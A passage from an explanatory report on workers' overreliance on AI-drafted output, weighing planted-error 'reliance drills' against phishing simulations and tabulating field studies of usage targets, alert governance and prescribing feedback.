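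Earlier experiments support parts of the idea. In Bahner's experiment, trainees checked an automated aid more if they had seen it fail. The trials in Pakistan showed that planted errors can be used to measure overreliance, but not that they reduce it.

The closest established practice is the phishing simulation, in which an employer sends staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Hunter and colleagues use it as their model, and suggest that large firms could run their own drills while smaller ones hire specialists. But checking an AI draft differs from spotting a scam. An employee can delete a suspicious email and lose nothing, whereas the claims handler still has to answer her customer. The faulty draft also comes from a tool her employer told her to use, not from a stranger. And although people can often spot a scam from the email itself, she has to open the policy to see that "60 days"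 is the wrong deadline.

A rising pass rate on either kind of test may mean only that people have learned to recognize the tests. For AI drafts, the better measure is how many real errors reach customers from teams with drills, compared with similar teams without them.

### The field evidence side by side

In this table, only the study of the software company measured how often people checked AI output, and it had no comparison group without the target.

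| Measure | Comparison | Result | Duration | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower usage target (Gong and colleagues) | Branches that had switched and branches that had not | 29 fewer queries a month, 26 of them repeated or off-task; sales up 7% | Up to 6 months | Yes |
| Doubled output target (He and colleagues) | The same company in early 2025 and in April 2026 | 2.09 times the pull requests; human review down from 89% to 68% | 10 months after the announcement | Yes |
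| Alert governance (Xie and colleagues) | None; a review of research | Alerts that need no action add to nurses' burden; no causal test of governance | Not applicable | In some systems |
| Written justification and peer comparison (Meeker and colleagues) | Practices chosen at random and control practices | Less inappropriate prescribing; part of the effect later faded | Follow-up 12 months after the end | No |
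| Monthly feedback (*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*) | The same clinics before, during and after | Prescribing at 35.2%, then 23.0%, then 28.9% of visits | Follow-up 14 months after the end | No |
| Reliance drills (Hunter and colleagues) | Proposed: students with and without drills | None; the paper proposes a trial | Proposed: one hour | Yes |
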